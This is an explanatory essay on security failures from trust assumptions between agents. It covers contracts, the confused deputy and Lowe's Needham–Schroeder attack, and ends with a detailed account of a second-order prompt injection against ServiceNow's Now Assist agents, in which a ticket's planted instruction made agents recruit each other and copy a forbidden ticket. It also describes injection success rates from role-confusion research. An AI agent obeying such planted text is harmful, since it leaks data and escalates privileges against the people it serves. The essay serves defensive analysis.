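# When multi-agent systems work as designed and are still insecure: trust assumptions between agents

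## What "working as designed" means, and what it leaves out

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that exchange messages, tasks or data. An agent is a program that takes actions towards a goal. In current AI products, it is usually a language model with tools it can call, such as a mail client, a database or a payment service. Companies split work among agents much as they split it among staff. For example, one agent reads customer messages and another issues refunds.

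Engineers judge a multi-agent system against its specification, which describes what a part or the whole system should do. A part conforms when it meets its specification. A security policy defines what must never happen, such as an unauthorized user reading or changing a record. Even if every part conforms, the system can still let an attacker read or change what the policy protects. This can happen when one part makes a trust assumption, which means it takes something to be true of another part without checking.

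Agents often make such assumptions because they delegate, meaning that one agent hands a task, and often the authority for it, to another. *PCM* (2026), a proposal for messages that carry evidence for their own claims, gives two examples: a planning agent delegates to a coding agent, and a customer-service agent asks a payments agent for a refund. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) points out that an agent that can only make suggestions leaves the work to its user. Giving an agent more authority therefore makes it more useful, but also increases the risk. In some designs, the request carries the authority with it, for example as a token good for one refund on one order. In others, the receiving agent already holds standing credentials, and the request only tells it how to use them. The receiving agent must then either check that the requester had the right to ask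 or assume it.

An orchestrator is the agent or program that decides which agent does what next. It may be ordinary code with a fixed order of steps, or a language model that reads the task and the results so far and picks the next agent. If it is a model, any text it reads can influence its choice. Standards such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A) define how messages are exchanged, and engineers can prove useful properties of those exchanges. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) describes a method that guarantees in advance that agents will never deadlock, that is, wait for one another forever. The guarantee covers only the structure of the exchange, not whether what the models write is correct.

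### Three different failures

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses a refund agent as an example. A policy service supplies authorisation information, and the agent may issue refunds only within the authorised limit. Suppose the shop running this agent finds that it has been losing money. There are at least three possible explanations.

The agent may have broken its specification, for example by paying out $150 when the limit was $100. That is a bug, and a decent test would have found it.

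An agent may follow its specification exactly and still violate the security policy, because the specification permits what the policy forbids. Suppose the specification caps each refund at $100 but doesn't limit the number of refunds per order. A customer who asks ten times then collects $1,000. Testing against the specification won't reveal this problem, because the agent is behaving as specified.

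In the remaining story, which matters most here, every part met its specification. Each specification looks reasonable on its own, so an engineer could inspect the parts separately and find nothing wrong, but one part relied on another for something it didn't guarantee. The refund agent treats an authorisation record as proof that a manager approved the refund. The policy service guarantees only that it will store and return records, and a form on the shop's public website can write to it.

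A bad specification can be hard to tell from a false assumption between parts. WPA2, the standard that protects Wi-Fi networks, fits both descriptions. When a device joins a network, a four-message handshake agrees a fresh key, and a separate protocol encrypts the traffic with it. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) reports that the handshake had gone more than a decade without any attack except password guessing. Researchers had proved that the handshake keeps its key secret and that the encryption protocol is secure. Vanhoef got devices to reinstall a key already in use, which reset a counter that must never repeat under the same key and made encrypted traffic readable. The flaw was in the standard, so correct implementations had it too. I see no need to choose between the two descriptions, because the answer depends on where one draws the edges of a part. If the whole standard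 is one part, its specification broke the policy. If the handshake and the encryption protocol are separate parts, the encryption relied on the handshake to install each key only once, and the handshake's proof had never covered this.

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) locates a requirement in the environment, the world outside the machine. A specification is a restricted form of requirement, which gives programmers enough to build the machine without knowing anything further about that world. This restriction makes specifications usable, but it leaves gaps because it hides whatever facts about the world the requirement depended on. In September 1993 a plane landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm, and its computer-controlled brakes did nothing for nine seconds because the braking system had not recognised the landing. The plane ran off the runway, hit an earth bank and caught fire.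 The textbook *Software Engineering*, in its section *Reliability requirements*, reports the inquiry's finding that the braking software had operated according to its specification. That accident happened without an attacker, whereas in security someone is actively looking for the conditions under which the assumption fails.

Ciliberto and colleagues describe a system in which an agent must prove, before each action, that the action keeps a set of records within agreed constraints. This protects anything real only if two further conditions hold. The records must remain a valid description of the world (they call this fidelity), and every world that compliant records can describe must be safe (adequacy). Fidelity fails, for instance, if the records show a payment that fits the budget but leave out a fee the service has added. Their theorem holds even for a malicious agent, but people still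 have to establish fidelity and adequacy for each deployment.

### A promise with a condition

Computer scientists have a standard way of writing down what a part of a system relies on. In *Composing Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport (1993) write a specification as E ⇒ M, which means that the system guarantees the property M if its environment (everything outside it) satisfies E. Later work calls the pair an assume-guarantee contract and writes A for the assumption and G for the guarantee. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) defines a valid implementation as one that satisfies A ⇒ G and a valid environment as one that satisfies A.

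The arrow is the ordinary "if … then" of logic, so the whole statement is true whenever A is false. If a refund agent's contract assumes that authorisations are genuine, the agent still formally meets that contract when it pays out on a forged one.

Testing has the same limitation. A tester chooses inputs that satisfy the assumption A and checks that the guarantee G holds. Ten thousand passes are good evidence for A ⇒ G, but they are no evidence that A will hold once other people's software supplies the inputs.

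A designer can't make assumption A hold by stating it more firmly. Abadi and Lamport stress that an assumption about the environment does not constrain the environment. A keyboard's specification may assume that nobody presses two keys at once, but the keyboard can't control the user's fingers. A designer can't do without assumptions either. Abadi and Lamport (1994) observe in *Open Systems in TLA* that no system behaves as intended in a sufficiently hostile environment. Their example is a circuit built for inputs of 0 and 1 that receives a voltage halfway between.

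What designers can do is have the parts discharge one another's assumptions. Suppose that a system has parts 1 to n, and that part i guarantees Mᵢ if its own environment satisfies Eᵢ. The other parts belong to that environment. Abadi and Lamport then conclude that the whole guarantees M under the assumption E, given three conditions:

- M₁ ∧ … ∧ Mₙ ⇒ M (the parts' guarantees add up to the system's guarantee);
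- E ∧ M₁ ∧ … ∧ Mₙ ⇒ Eᵢ for every i (whatever each part assumes, the outside world and the parts really do supply);
- each part satisfies Eᵢ ⇒ Mᵢ.

Tests of single parts cover only the last line. We call the middle line the matching condition. When one part makes a false trust assumption about another, this condition does not hold, usually because nobody wrote it down.

The reasoning looks circular because two parts may each rely on the other. It still works for claims that something bad never happens, which logicians call safety properties, because the first part to misbehave would have to do so while its own assumption still held, which its guarantee rules out. The argument can fail for claims that something will eventually happen. If each of two parts guarantees to send a signal once the other has sent one, neither might ever send a signal, and both guarantees would still hold. Much of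 a security policy consists of claims that something never happens, so circularity is not the main worry, but some security properties, including secrecy, can fail for other reasons when parts are combined.

In the emergency-braking system that Narter and colleagues analyse, the vehicle component assumes that commands to move will keep recurring, and the supervising component's contract guarantees that they will. Nobody has a general method for matching assumptions to guarantees in this way for language models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists contracts between language-model agents as an open challenge because the agents' outputs vary from run to run. Xiao and colleagues have made a start with a monitor that distinguishes a failed assumption from a broken guarantee while an agent runs. But the monitor uses deterministic tests of which tool the agent called, with what arguments,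 and under which permission. Such tests can't check whether the user wanted the action, which is the assumption that matters most in the next example.

### Two agents and a missing guarantee

Agent 1 reads a person's documents and summarises them. Agent 2 holds the person's bank credentials and acts on agent 1's messages. Their contracts might read as follows.

| | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
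| Agent 1 | The documents are legible. | Each message accurately summarises what agent 1 read. |
| Agent 2 | Each message from agent 1 expresses the user's wishes. | Every payment is one that the user wished for. |

The matching condition requires agent 1's guarantee to imply agent 2's assumption. The guarantee doesn't imply it, because an accurate summary of a document expresses the wishes of whoever wrote the document.

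As long as the user gives agent 1 only their own notes, nobody will notice the problem. The assumption that every request comes from the user happens to be true, and even a test of the two agents together will pass. Then the user connects an email inbox, and a stranger posing as a supplier writes that payments should now go to a different account. Agent 1 reports this accurately, and agent 2 sends a payment to that account. An investigator who reads the logs will find an accurate summary and a payment that matches it.

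A more accurate agent 1 would not have helped. If anything a sloppy one might have dropped the fatal line. Signed messages would not have helped either, since a signature shows who sent a message and leaves open whether its content is true; *PCM* makes the point that a lying agent with its own key "signs its own lie", and agent 1 wasn't even lying. In a longer chain the damage spreads, because a false claim that one agent accepts becomes a premise for every agent downstream. No attacker is necessary. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, describe an agent that extracts the wrong user number from a conversation and a second agent that duly looks up the wrong person's account. (They drafted their list of threats with generative AI, so it illustrates what can go wrong and is no guide to how often it does.)

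There are ways to close the gap, but all have drawbacks. Agent 1could attach a record of where each request came from, but that record has to survive summarising. Agent 2 could treat messages as reports and ask the user before it pays, though Ciliberto and colleagues remark that asking about every action defeats much of the purpose of delegating. Or the user could keep strangers' documents away from agent 1, which would make the assistant much less useful.

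### The confused deputy

The best-known story of this kind comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy calls it "nearly true", with inessential details changed. It took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file called (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own home directory. The same directory held the company's billing information, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A user learned that name and supplied it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the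 file because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Hardy asks who is to blame and considers the obvious repairs. The compiler can't refuse files in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse SYSX, because that name didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code and some users may have legitimate access to SYSX. A list of forbidden files would need attention every time someone added a file. Hardy says the code that produced the output was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff granted the licence for the sake of a different file.

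The compiler relied on the operating system to refuse any file that the user had no right to overwrite. The operating system relied on licensed programs to use their licence only for their own work. Neither had guaranteed that it would do this. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy, a term still used for a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

Access lists permit this even when they work as designed. An access list attaches to each file the names of those who may use it, and the system checks whether the program making a request has permission. The compiler had permission to write in SYSX, so the system correctly allowed the write. It never checked on whose behalf the compiler was acting. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this kind of permission ambient authority, because it applies to whatever the program does without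 the program selecting which authority to use. Checking the user's rights instead of the compiler's would not work, because the compiler must write its statistics to a file that ordinary users may not touch. Tymshare tried a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" between its own authority and its user's, but some applications soon needed to switch among more than two sets of authority.

Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. The compiler holds one capability, for the statistics file, and uses it to write statistics. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a second capability, for the file that should receive it. A user with no right to overwrite the billing file has no capability for it to pass, and the file's name alone doesn't grant access. Because the user's request includes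 the permission to write the output, the compiler doesn't need to use its own.

Access control and object capabilities, in which capabilities are references to objects, are fundamentally different, as Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. Some people regard the difference as bookkeeping because a table of who may do what to which file can be read by column as access lists or by row as capabilities. Miller and colleagues concede that a deputy can still become confused if it tries every capability it holds until one works. To be safe, it must keep each authority tied to the purpose for which it received it.

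### Prompt injection

A language model is poorly suited to that. In a prompt injection, someone places text in the data a model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), gives the example of software for recruiters. The developer's instruction tells the model to score a CV against the job's requirements, and the CV follows as data. A candidate who hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it may get the interview. In a second-order prompt injection, the agent that reads such text gets another agent to act on it.

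David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece to warn security staff against comparing the attack to a similar, long-standing one on databases that use the query language SQL. In the database attack, a visitor types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this by passing the visitor's text separately from the query, so that the database engine never treats it as a command. A language model has no place for such a boundary, because instructions and data arrive as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text the model works on, and the model predicts the next token.

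Developers label the sequence with tags that mark which text came from the user, which came from a tool and which is the model's own reasoning, and training teaches the model to obey some sources and only read others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the tags govern how a model perceives its input. They wrapped identical web text in each kind of tag and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the model's internal activity which tag surrounded a token. Because the text was identical, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then ran the probes on a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small model. With the correct tags, the probes gave text from the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the whole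 conversation wrapped in user tags. The model was identifying its reasoning by how the text sounded, and the tags made little difference. This confusion also affected behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes found the least confusion to 70% where they found the most.

Plain injections mostly failed in Ye and colleagues' experiments, succeeding 0–2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, and models have improved since. Ye and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised what common attacks look like, and they point to human attackers who vary their wording and succeed nearly every time. If they are right, training makes a successful injection less likely but does not create a boundary.

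David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler could have kept two capabilities separate, each for its own purpose, but a model that holds two capabilities still decides which to use, and for what, by reading a sequence that includes the attacker's text. David C therefore recommends limits that ordinary code enforces outside the model, and passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Under this rule, once agent 1 has opened a stranger's email, nothing it sends can make agent 2 pay a bill, even the real supplier's bill that the user wanted paid.

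## An authentication protocol that passed its analysis and was broken: Needham–Schroeder

Experts can miss a false trust assumption even in a system of three short messages. In *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, Needham and Schroeder (1978) proposed several protocols (fixed sequences of messages) that let two parties on a network establish each other's identity. They assumed that an intruder could have access to every communication path and copy, alter, replay or invent messages. They wrote that this view might seem extreme but was the only safe one.

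One of the protocols uses public-key encryption. Each party has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and a secret key, the only key that can decrypt those messages. The full protocol has seven messages, but four only fetch public keys from a server, and parties who already have each other's public keys can skip those. In the remaining three, A is Alice, who starts the exchange, B is Bob, and {X}PK(B) means X encrypted with Bob's public key. Alice generates Na and Bob generates Nb, which are nonces, random numbers used for a single run.

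1. A → B: {Na, A}PK(B)
2. B → A: {Na, Nb}PK(A)
3. A → B: {Nb}PK(B)

Alice first sends Bob her name and a nonce, Na, encrypted for him. Bob decrypts the message and returns Na with his own nonce, Nb, encrypted for her. When Alice sees Na come back, she concludes that Bob is there, because only he could have decrypted her message. She then returns Nb, and Bob draws the same conclusion about her. An intruder gains nothing by replaying an old run, because it contains the wrong nonces.

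### What the logic of authentication established

Needham and Schroeder ended their paper by warning that such protocols are "prone to extremely subtle errors" that normal operation is unlikely to reveal, and they asked for techniques to verify them. Needham later helped develop one in *A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1990), which gives rules for working out what each party is entitled to believe after each message.

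In rough outline, Bob's side of their analysis begins with his assumptions that Nb is fresh, meaning that nobody has sent it before this run, and that it is a secret between him and Alice. Message 3 contains Nb. One rule lets him infer that Alice sent the message, because it contains a secret he shares with her. Because Nb is fresh, another rule lets him infer that she sent the message recently and still believes what it states. Bob concludes that Alice believes Na is a secret between the two of them, and Alice concludes that Bob believes the same of Nb. Burrows and colleagues concluded that the two could go on to exchange data or other keys securely. The weakness they found was in the delivery of public keys, where an intruder could replay an old, compromised key.

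Message 3 itself contains only a number. The statement about Na comes from an earlier step, before the rules are applied, in which the analyst rewrites each message in an idealised form that includes what its sender must believe. Burrows and colleagues rewrote message 3 as a statement by Alice that Na is a secret between her and Bob, reasoning that she would not send the message unless she believed this. The idealised message therefore included Bob's name, which the real message did not contain.

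The logic's designers acknowledged that, although it allows for hostile intruders, they made "no attempt to deal with the authentication of an untrustworthy principal", a principal being any person, computer or service that takes part. A year later, in *A Semantics for a Logic of Authentication*, Abadi, one of the three designers, and Tuttle (1991) criticised the logic's related assumption that every party believes whatever it sends, which they considered unreasonable. They also asked exactly what a complete proof in the logic had proved. Nobody noticed the flaw in the Needham–Schroeder protocol for another four years.

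### Lowe's attack

In *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, Lowe (1995) assumed that the intruder was a user of the network with his own key, and that other users were willing to talk to him. The attack begins when Alice opens a genuine session with this intruder, Charlie (C).

| Step | Message | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → C: {Na, A}PK(C) | Charlie decrypts the message and learns Na. |
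| 2 | C, posing as A → B: {Na, A}PK(B) | Bob reads what looks like a request from Alice. |
| 3 | B → A: {Na, Nb}PK(A) | Charlie intercepts Bob's reply but can't read it. |
| 4 | C → A: {Na, Nb}PK(A) | Charlie forwards the reply unchanged. Alice finds Na in it and takes it for Charlie's answer. |
| 5 | A → C: {Nb}PK(C) | Alice completes her session with Charlie, who learns Nb. |
| 6 | C, posing as A → B: {Nb}PK(B) | Bob finds Nb and accepts that he is talking to Alice. |

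Alice followed the protocol. She encrypted her first message for Charlie, checked that her nonce came back, and returned the other nonce to him. Bob answered the person named in a well-formed request and checked that his own nonce came back. Charlie broke no encryption. He decrypted two messages, both of which Alice had encrypted for him, and passed on the one he couldn't read. Alice's log would show an ordinary session with Charlie, and Bob's would show an ordinary session with Alice. An investigator would have to compare the two logs and notice the same nonces under different names to see anything wrong.

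Step 4 works because public-key encryption controls who can read a message but does not reveal who wrote it. Anyone can encrypt a message for Alice, so a reply from Bob looks the same to her as a reply from Charlie. Lowe describes Charlie as using Alice as an oracle. She is also close to being a confused deputy, since she uses her secret key on Charlie's behalf to decrypt a message that he cannot decrypt himself.

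In the assume-guarantee terms of the previous section, Bob assumes that Alice will return Nb only to him, while Alice guarantees to return it to whomever she called. Her guarantee satisfies his assumption only if she called Bob.

The damage depends on how Bob authenticates later messages. Burrows and colleagues had suggested using the two nonces, as shared secrets, to sign them. Lowe points out that if Bob is a bank that does this, Charlie can include both nonces in a request to move £1,000 from Alice's account to his own. Meadows (1996), in *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol*, adds that proper digital signatures would prevent the transfer, but Bob would still believe that Alice had opened a session with him.

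### One extra name

Lowe's repair adds a single field, the responder's name, to the second message:

2′. B → A: {B, Na, Nb}PK(A)

At step 4, Alice would now find Bob's name where she expects Charlie's and would stop. Charlie can't change the name because he can't decrypt the message.

Lowe cites an earlier statement of this idea, Abadi and Needham's 1994 principle that a message should name someone if its meaning depends on that person's identity. Burrows and colleagues had also found a similar attack on a draft of X.509, an international standard. A dishonest party sends Bob a copy of an old message from Alice, gets Alice to start a session with him, gives her Bob's nonce as his own, and forwards her signed answer to Bob. To prevent this, they suggested putting Bob's name in the last message. They had therefore considered a dishonest insider, but earlier in the same paper they had passed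 the Needham–Schroeder protocol, which had the same weakness.

A program can find this attack by searching a model of the protocol. In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe (1996) used FDR, a model checker, which explores every sequence of events a model allows and reports one that violates a stated property. His model contained one initiator, one responder and an intruder who could intercept and replay messages, decrypt anything encrypted with his own key, and build new messages from the nonces he had learned. Lowe checked two properties. The model satisfied the first, that Alice accepts a session with Bob only if Bob has taken part. It violated the second, that Bob accepts a session with Alice only if Alice has tried to start one with him, and FDR produced the six steps above as a counterexample.

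On the repaired protocol FDR found no attack. That covered only a system in which Alice and Bob each take part in a single run, and more runs might have given Charlie more to work with. Lowe therefore proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on the small one. For an intruder who poses as Alice to Bob, the argument is short:

- Charlie has to return Nb, which Bob has sent only inside {Na, Nb, B}PK(A). (The order of the fields differs between the two papers.)
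- Charlie can't open that message, so he must get Alice to open it by replaying it to her in some other run.
- Alice will accept it only in a run that she started with Bob, using Na.
- In that case Alice really was trying to talk to Bob, and Bob's belief is true.

The proof also depends on conditions that Lowe listed: Charlie can't guess keys, secret keys stay secret, and nobody can alter or split an encrypted message without the key. The last condition can fail under cipher block chaining, a common way of encrypting long messages piece by piece, and Lowe wrote that the proof is not valid in that case.

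Others have since removed some of the conditions. Meadows used a different tool, which allows any number of runs, and included the delivery of public keys and the leaking of old nonces in the analysis. The tool found no attack on the repaired version. *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks* (Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner, 2008) proved the repaired protocol secure with actual cryptographic algorithms in place of idealised encryption.

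### Was the original protocol sound?

Needham was "jolly annoyed" by Lowe's result, according to Paulson's *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* (2022). Paulson, who knew Needham and has verified many protocols, thinks Needham had a point. The intruder assumed in 1978 controlled the network but was not a registered user. That intruder could not carry out Lowe's attack, because Alice would never open a session with him. Researchers later adopted a stronger standard intruder, who may also be a registered user. Paulson concludes that the protocol meets its own design criteria but fails against the newer intruder.

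In *Keynote Address*, Needham (2000) recalled having been "quite explicit" about those criteria in the 1978 paper: the people were honest, the programs were correct, and the environment was "thoroughly wicked". The paper clearly describes a hostile environment, but its support for the assumption of honesty is weaker. For that assumption, Paulson quotes a sentence about providing authentication to "principals that choose to communicate securely". Dishonest principals can also choose to communicate securely, and in context the sentence introduces a contrast with systems that force everyone to encrypt, not a claim about who is honest.

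Other parts of the paper give mixed evidence. Needham and Schroeder considered a badly run authentication server, and they expected outsiders to be careful "on a human level" in dealing with its clients, which suggests that they left the choice of whom to trust to people. But their section on digital signatures deals with two kinds of dishonest insider, a recipient who might alter a signed text and a sender who might disown one. It seems that they designed the three messages for honest users, and that a reader in 1978 would have had trouble finding this out.

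Meadows found attacks that need no insider, which complicates the claim that the protocol was sound in its own setting. In one, the intruder, posing as Alice, gets Bob to send message 2 and delivers it to Alice as message 1 of a new run. Alice reads Nb as a stranger's name and asks the server for that stranger's key in an unencrypted request, which reveals Nb to the intruder. This works only if Alice can't tell a name from a random number. Paulson is dismissive of attacks in which fields of different lengths pass for one another, and sensible formatting would prevent this one. But the defence of the original protocol then has to assume such formatting as well as honest users. Lowe's extra field happens to block these attacks too, because the three encrypted messages then contain two, three and one items, so Alice can't mistake one for another.

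### What was left of the proof

Lowe calls the 1990 proof incorrect. Paulson takes a milder view in *The Descent of BAN*, an essay on the BAN logic used in the proof, which is nicknamed after its authors' initials. He describes Lowe's attack as a classic case of disagreement about working assumptions. He thinks it was defensible to assume that the protocol gives no secrets away, because specialists already knew how to investigate that separately.

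The milder view is right about the derivation, but it doesn't help anyone who relied on the conclusion. Bob's belief follows from the premise that Nb stays between him and Alice. That premise is true if Alice starts sessions only with people she can trust. Needham and Schroeder assumed she would, according to *Environmental Requirements for Authentication Protocols* (Canetti, Meadows and Syverson, 2002), but Bob has no way to check. Even if he knows that Alice is honest and her software is correct, he is still exposed, because his safety depends on her dealings with a third party he has never heard of.

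In a small research network the premise might well hold for years. It stops holding when the network admits its first dishonest user and an honest user opens a session with him. The proof is still valid after that, but Bob can no longer use it to conclude that he is talking to Alice. Anyone who relies on such a proof therefore needs to know its premises and recheck them whenever the set of users changes.

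An analysis that assumes the stronger intruder still depends on premises, though less demanding ones. Canetti and colleagues argue that even today's standard intruder model leaves out some threats, such as other protocols that run alongside and share the same secrets. In an example from his own work, Paulson verified a protocol that could authenticate any number of parties to one another. His method could not handle the protocol's unusual way of hiding keys, so he replaced it with ordinary encryption. In the original protocol, any one participant who cheated could obtain every session key handed out in that run.

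## ServiceNow's AI agents that recruit one another

ServiceNow sells cloud software that organisations use to run help desks and other internal services. It has 8,400 business customers, according to SecurityBrief. When an employee's laptop breaks, for example, they file a ticket for support staff to handle. ServiceNow has added AI agents that sort tickets, look things up and change records. It sold them as Now Assist and has since renamed them Otto.

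In November 2025 Aaron Costello published an attack on these agents. He led security research at AppOmni, which sells security products for such software. In the attack, a user with almost no rights got an administrator's agents to hand over a ticket the user was not allowed to read. When Costello reported this, ServiceNow told him the agents were behaving as intended.

### How the agents find each other

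Now Assist agents can call on one another even if nobody has placed them in the same workflow. AppOmni lists three conditions, and ServiceNow's default settings satisfied all of them:

- The language model behind the agents must support agent discovery. Customers could choose ServiceNow's own model, which was the default, or one from Azure OpenAI, and both supported it.
- The agents must belong to the same team. Agents that an administrator publishes to the same channel, such as ServiceNow's chatbot Virtual Agent, join one team automatically.
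- The agent to be called must be marked as discoverable. Publishing an agent marks it.

Two components then route the work. The AiA ReAct Engine passes information between agents and assigns them tasks. When the engine needs an agent for a task, the Orchestrator searches the team for the most suitable one. Together they do the job of an orchestrator as defined earlier, although ServiceNow uses that name only for the second. According to Costello, most users and even platform administrators don't know that either component exists.

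ServiceNow documented this behaviour in *Understand the Now Assist AI agents*, which it updated a few weeks before Costello's article. The page describes agents that seek help from the Orchestrator when they run into difficulty. It also lists enforcing security standards among the Orchestrator's duties, so a customer might expect some check on which agents can recruit which others. The only checks Costello describes are whether an agent is on the team and whether it is discoverable.

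### One ticket copied into another

For his demonstration, Costello published two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One categorised incidents and could read and summarise a ticket. The other, the Record Management agent, could read, create and update tickets and related records. He then created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's.

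That user filed a ticket whose description included an instruction for any agent that read it. The agent was to copy the contents of another ticket into this one before continuing its task, and to look for a more capable agent if it couldn't do so itself. The administrator then set the categorising agent to work on the new ticket. The user later opened their own ticket and found in it the contents of the ticket they weren't allowed to read.

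| Step | Authority used | Why the system allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The user files a ticket. | The user's | The user may file tickets. |
| The categorising agent reads it. | The administrator's | The administrator may read it. |
| The Orchestrator brings in the Record Management agent. | None over any record | Both agents are on one team, and the second is discoverable. |
| The forbidden ticket is read. | The administrator's | The administrator may read it. |
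| Its contents go into the user's ticket. | The administrator's | The administrator may update tickets. |
| The user opens their own ticket. | The user's | The user may read it. |

By default, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the person who started the interaction, regardless of who wrote the text they read. The access list on the forbidden ticket would have stopped the user who wrote the text, but the system checked the administrator's rights instead and correctly allowed the request. The agents were a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

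The user never had access to the agents, because Costello had restricted the channel to the administrator. That restriction also meant that the agents did everything with an administrator's rights.

This was a second-order prompt injection in the sense defined earlier, since one agent read the text and got another to act on it. (AppOmni uses the term more broadly, for attacks through data that an agent processes rather than direct input from its user, in line with the explanation in CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*.) Recruitment can greatly increase the possible damage. If an injection can use only the tools of the agent a that reads it, its reach is Tools(a). If a can recruit anyone on its team T, the reach becomes the union of Tools(b) for every agent b in T.

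Someone who reviewed the categorising agent alone would therefore have judged it fairly harmless, since it could only read and summarise. That judgement would also become outdated once an administrator published an email-sending agent to the same channel, because an injection that reached the categorising agent could then send email too, even though that agent hadn't changed. In other tests, Costello used more elaborate instructions to make agents email data out of the system and give a malicious user the administrator role.

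### Why the injection protection did not stop it

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the tests. It is part of Now Assist Guardian, a language model that checks the other models' inputs and outputs. ServiceNow trained it on known techniques such as role play, persuasion and commands to ignore earlier instructions, and warns in *Now Assist Guardian* that the protection may miss some attempts.

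The protection could be on without blocking anything. In July 2025, ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* described blocking as an option that administrators could add to logging. Another version of the page explains that the protection is on by default, with Guardian logging attempts. Costello reports that the protection was enabled but doesn't specify whether he had set it to block. Guardian may have failed to detect the instruction, or it may have detected it and only logged it.

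Blocking would have helped only if Guardian had detected the attack, which was hard to detect. The same request would have been legitimate if the administrator had typed it, and a classifier can't reliably infer from the wording who wrote it. Guardian could treat every instruction in a ticket as suspect, but tickets are largely requests, such as to reset a password or give a new colleague access to a shared folder. A filter strict enough to catch Costello's ticket might also block a lot of ordinary help-desk work.

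### Intended behaviour and risky defaults

ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain the settings more clearly. Costello told The Hacker News that he found the discovery alarming because it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options".

ServiceNow's position is defensible. Agents that can call on one another save customers from designing every workflow in advance. An agent can't be useful to an administrator without some of the administrator's rights. Customers could also change every setting involved, as AppOmni itself stresses.

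AppOmni calls the settings misconfigurations, an odd word for defaults. The word places the fault with customers, and AppOmni has a remedy to sell them. It launched AgentGuard, a monitoring product for ServiceNow agents, together with the finding, and the article recommends it repeatedly. This commercial interest is a reason for caution about Costello's claim that organisations that don't examine their settings closely are "likely already at risk". The demonstration itself is credible because ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour. But Costello ran the attack on a system he had set up himself, and AppOmni reports no case of anyone using it against a real organisation.

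The three defaults were also not enough for the attack to succeed. AppOmni states that such attacks work only when the agents' tools run fully autonomously, which it doesn't list among the defaults. In its later research, the Record Management agent's tool for creating records required approval before it acted. The defaults explain how one agent could recruit another, but it is unclear from Costello's account whether the recruited agent's other tools acted without approval as shipped or because he had set them to.

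Even so, ServiceNow chose the defaults, and so decided what would happen to customers who didn't choose their own settings. According to Costello, many of them didn't realise that their agents shared a team. The behaviour was "intended" in the sense that the agents met their specification. But the customer also had a security policy, set out in the ticket's access list, that barred this user from reading the ticket, and the user read it anyway. Clearer documentation helps only the administrators who read it and change the settings.

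### Supervision and separate teams

AppOmni's first remedy is supervised execution, in which a person approves each action before a tool carries it out. The Record Management agent would no longer assume that another agent's request reflects what the administrator wants, because the administrator would have to confirm it. An attentive administrator who had asked the system to categorise a ticket would probably wonder why it now proposed to copy a different ticket into that one.

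Supervision depends on the approver's attention. Costello's instruction presented the copying as a necessary step in the original task, so a request to approve it might well look routine. AppOmni recommends supervision for tools that send email or can create, read, update or delete records, which covers most of what a help-desk agent does. People who approve dozens of ordinary actions a day are likely to approve a bad one. An administrator can also make supervised tools run autonomously by turning on one system property, which is off by default.

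The second remedy is to put agents into separate teams, each with only the agents that one task needs. The Orchestrator can't recruit outside the team, so the categorising agent couldn't have reached the Record Management agent. This remedy is more reliable than the first because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. AppOmni concedes that an injection could still misuse whatever the agents on the team can do. A single agent that both reads strangers' text and changes sensitive records would remain exposed, because an attack wouldn't need to recruit another agent. Separate teams also lose much of the benefit of discovery, since someone must again work out in advance which agents need each other.

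### BodySnatcher, which ServiceNow patched

Costello reported another finding, which he named BodySnatcher, to ServiceNow on 23 October 2025. The company fixed it on 30 October, before his article on recruitment appeared. It became public in January 2026 as CVE-2025-12420, an entry in the standard catalogue of security vulnerabilities.

According to AppOmni, the flaw was in how outside services such as Slack connect to ServiceNow's chatbot. The outside service identifies itself with a secret, and ServiceNow then matches the sender to a user account. For a new group of connections meant for AI agents, ServiceNow had given every customer the same secret and required only an email address to match a sender to an account. Anyone who learned the secret could send messages to a customer's system as any user whose email address they knew.

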